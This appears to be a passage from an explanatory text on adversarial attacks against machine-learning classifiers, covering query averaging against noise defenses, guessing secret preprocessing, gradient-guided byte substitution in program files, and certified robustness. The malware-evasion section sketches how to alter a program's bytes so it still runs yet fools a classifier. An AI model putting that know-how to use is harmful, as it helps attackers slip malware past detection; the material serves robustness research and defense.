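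### When the attacker can only send queries

BPDA needs the classifier's gradient, which an attacker using an online service usually cannot compute. The attacker can train a surrogate model and attack it with both tools, but the resulting images may not fool the service's classifier. Otherwise, the attacker has to work from the service's answers, which may be scores for each label or just the final label.

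The attacker can still use EOT's averaging in a limited form, by submitting the same image several times and averaging the scores. Suppose a change to the image would lower the correct label's lead by 0.01, but the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every answer. An attacker who compares one query before the change with one after it will misjudge the change about 44% of the time. Averaging ten queries at each point lowers this to about 33%, but each comparison then takes 20 queries instead of two.

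In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on defenses that add noise. Their own defense adds Gaussian noise to a network's internal features, not to the image. They argue that an attacker is more likely to choose the wrong direction when the noise is large compared with the attacker's trial changes, and when the loss is sensitive to the features that receive the noise.

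The table shows accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network with this defense. Square tries random square patches and keeps the ones that help the attack. SignHunt flips the signs of parts of the perturbation, and NES estimates a gradient from random trial changes to the input.

| Queries averaged per point | Total queries | Square | SignHunt | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 58.4% | 42.4% | 77.9% |
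| 5 | 1,000 | 53.0% | 27.1% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 45.5% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 46.7% | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 23.1% | 17.0% | 86.0% |

Without the defense, Square left 0.1% accuracy after 10,000 queries, so the noise protects against an attacker who ignores it. Averaging removes much of that protection. Square lowered accuracy further with 1,000 queries in groups of five than with 10,000 single queries. Accuracy under SignHunt fell only from 43.2% to 42.4% between 1,000 and 10,000 single queries, which suggests that noise rather than the query limit was limiting the attack.

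Averaging made NES weaker for the same number of queries. NES already combines many noisy measurements to estimate each gradient, so repeating each measurement mainly reduces the number of steps it can take. Gao and colleagues' white-box experiments also found that using the computation for more steps can work better than averaging within each step.

The noise was more effective inside the network than on the image. Square with ten-query averages reduced accuracy to 3.2% when the defense added noise to the input and to 23.1% when it added noise to the features. Nguyen and colleagues chose the two noise levels to reduce accuracy on unaltered images by about the same amount.

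These results are little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker with white-box access, who could differentiate through the noisy features and average the gradients with EOT. The defense relies on the service keeping its network private, and perhaps also limiting how many similar queries one user can send.

### When the preprocessing is secret

An attacker may have the classifier but not know how the defense preprocesses the image. The attacker then cannot run BPDA's forward pass, which requires the actual preprocessing. Substituting the identity function on both passes would only attack the undefended classifier.

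Partial knowledge of a defense can be enough to attack it. If the attacker knows that a service uses JPEG compression but not the quality level, EOT can average over the plausible levels as if the defender chose one at random. Shin and Song's attack on several JPEG quality levels at once worked in a similar way. The attacker could also guess the image size a network expects, or collect photographs to imitate a secret database of patches.

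Guessing works less well when there are many possible defenses with little in common, because one perturbation must then work against many of them. If the attacker can submit test images, the outputs may help narrow the possibilities.

Under the usual white-box rules, keeping an algorithm secret doesn't count toward robustness. Secrecy may still delay an attacker, but the protection may disappear once someone discovers the algorithm.

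### Words and program files

A pixel value can change slightly and remain valid, but a word or a byte of a program cannot. A byte's numerical value is also a poor guide to what it does. On common x86 processors, for example, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so adding 1 may reverse a program's logic.

A neural network that takes words or bytes as input usually first converts each one to a list of numbers called an embedding. The network is differentiable from there on, so the attacker can compute how a small change to the embedding would affect the loss. But the changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real word or byte.

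The attacker can still use the gradient to rank replacements. If u is the gradient and e and e′ are the embeddings of the old and new byte, the predicted change in the loss is the inner product

u · (e′ − e).

Suppose u is (1, 0.5) and the current embedding is (0, 0). A byte with embedding (2, −3) has a predicted gain of 0.5, and one with embedding (0.5, 1) has a predicted gain of 1.0. The gradient is only reliable for small changes to the embedding, and both of these are large. The attacker therefore has to run the real classifier on the most promising replacements to see which ones work.

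This search can be very large. If a program file has 1,000 bytes that the attacker may change freely, there are 255,000 ways to change one of them and about 32 billion ways to change two. The gradient narrows the search to a manageable shortlist, but BPDA and EOT don't perform the search itself.

The changed input must also remain valid. A changed program must still run and do what its author intended, so an attacker might change only bytes that the program never executes or replace instructions with equivalent ones. A changed sentence must keep its meaning, since deleting "not" from a film review may change the correct label as well as the classifier's answer. None of these requirements corresponds to an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, and the gradient contains no information about them.

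Certificates for such inputs also need different rules. Hu and colleagues name malware classification as a safety-critical use of machine learning and cite *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which applies derandomized smoothing to a malware classifier. Derandomized smoothing takes a vote over a fixed set of partial views of the input instead of random noisy copies. Suppose a defender divides a file into 100 sections and classifies each one separately, and 70 look malicious while 30 look harmless. An attacker who overwrites 19 sections can flip at most 19 votes, which leaves 51 against 49, so the file still counts as malware. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker overwrites few enough sections, no matter how much each byte in them changes.

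### Why a failed attack proves so little

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method can. One adversarial example disproves the claim that a classifier is robust around a particular image, and enough of them disprove a claimed robust accuracy. This holds even if the attacker found them with a poor substitute, a noisy gradient or a lucky guess.

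A failed attack doesn't show that a different one would also fail. Repeated failures are some evidence of robustness, especially when the attacks are varied and the classifier has usable gradients. The adversarially trained defense of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack in 2018, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%, a small decline after years of stronger attacks. But only a proof can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy, however many attacks have failed.

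RobustBench includes one small network with both a robustness proof and an attack result. The proof guarantees at least 32.24% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64%, so no future attack within the same perturbation budget can lower the result by more than 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The top-ranked network does far better under every attack tried so far, but its entry lists no proof that a new attack won't find many more adversarial examples.
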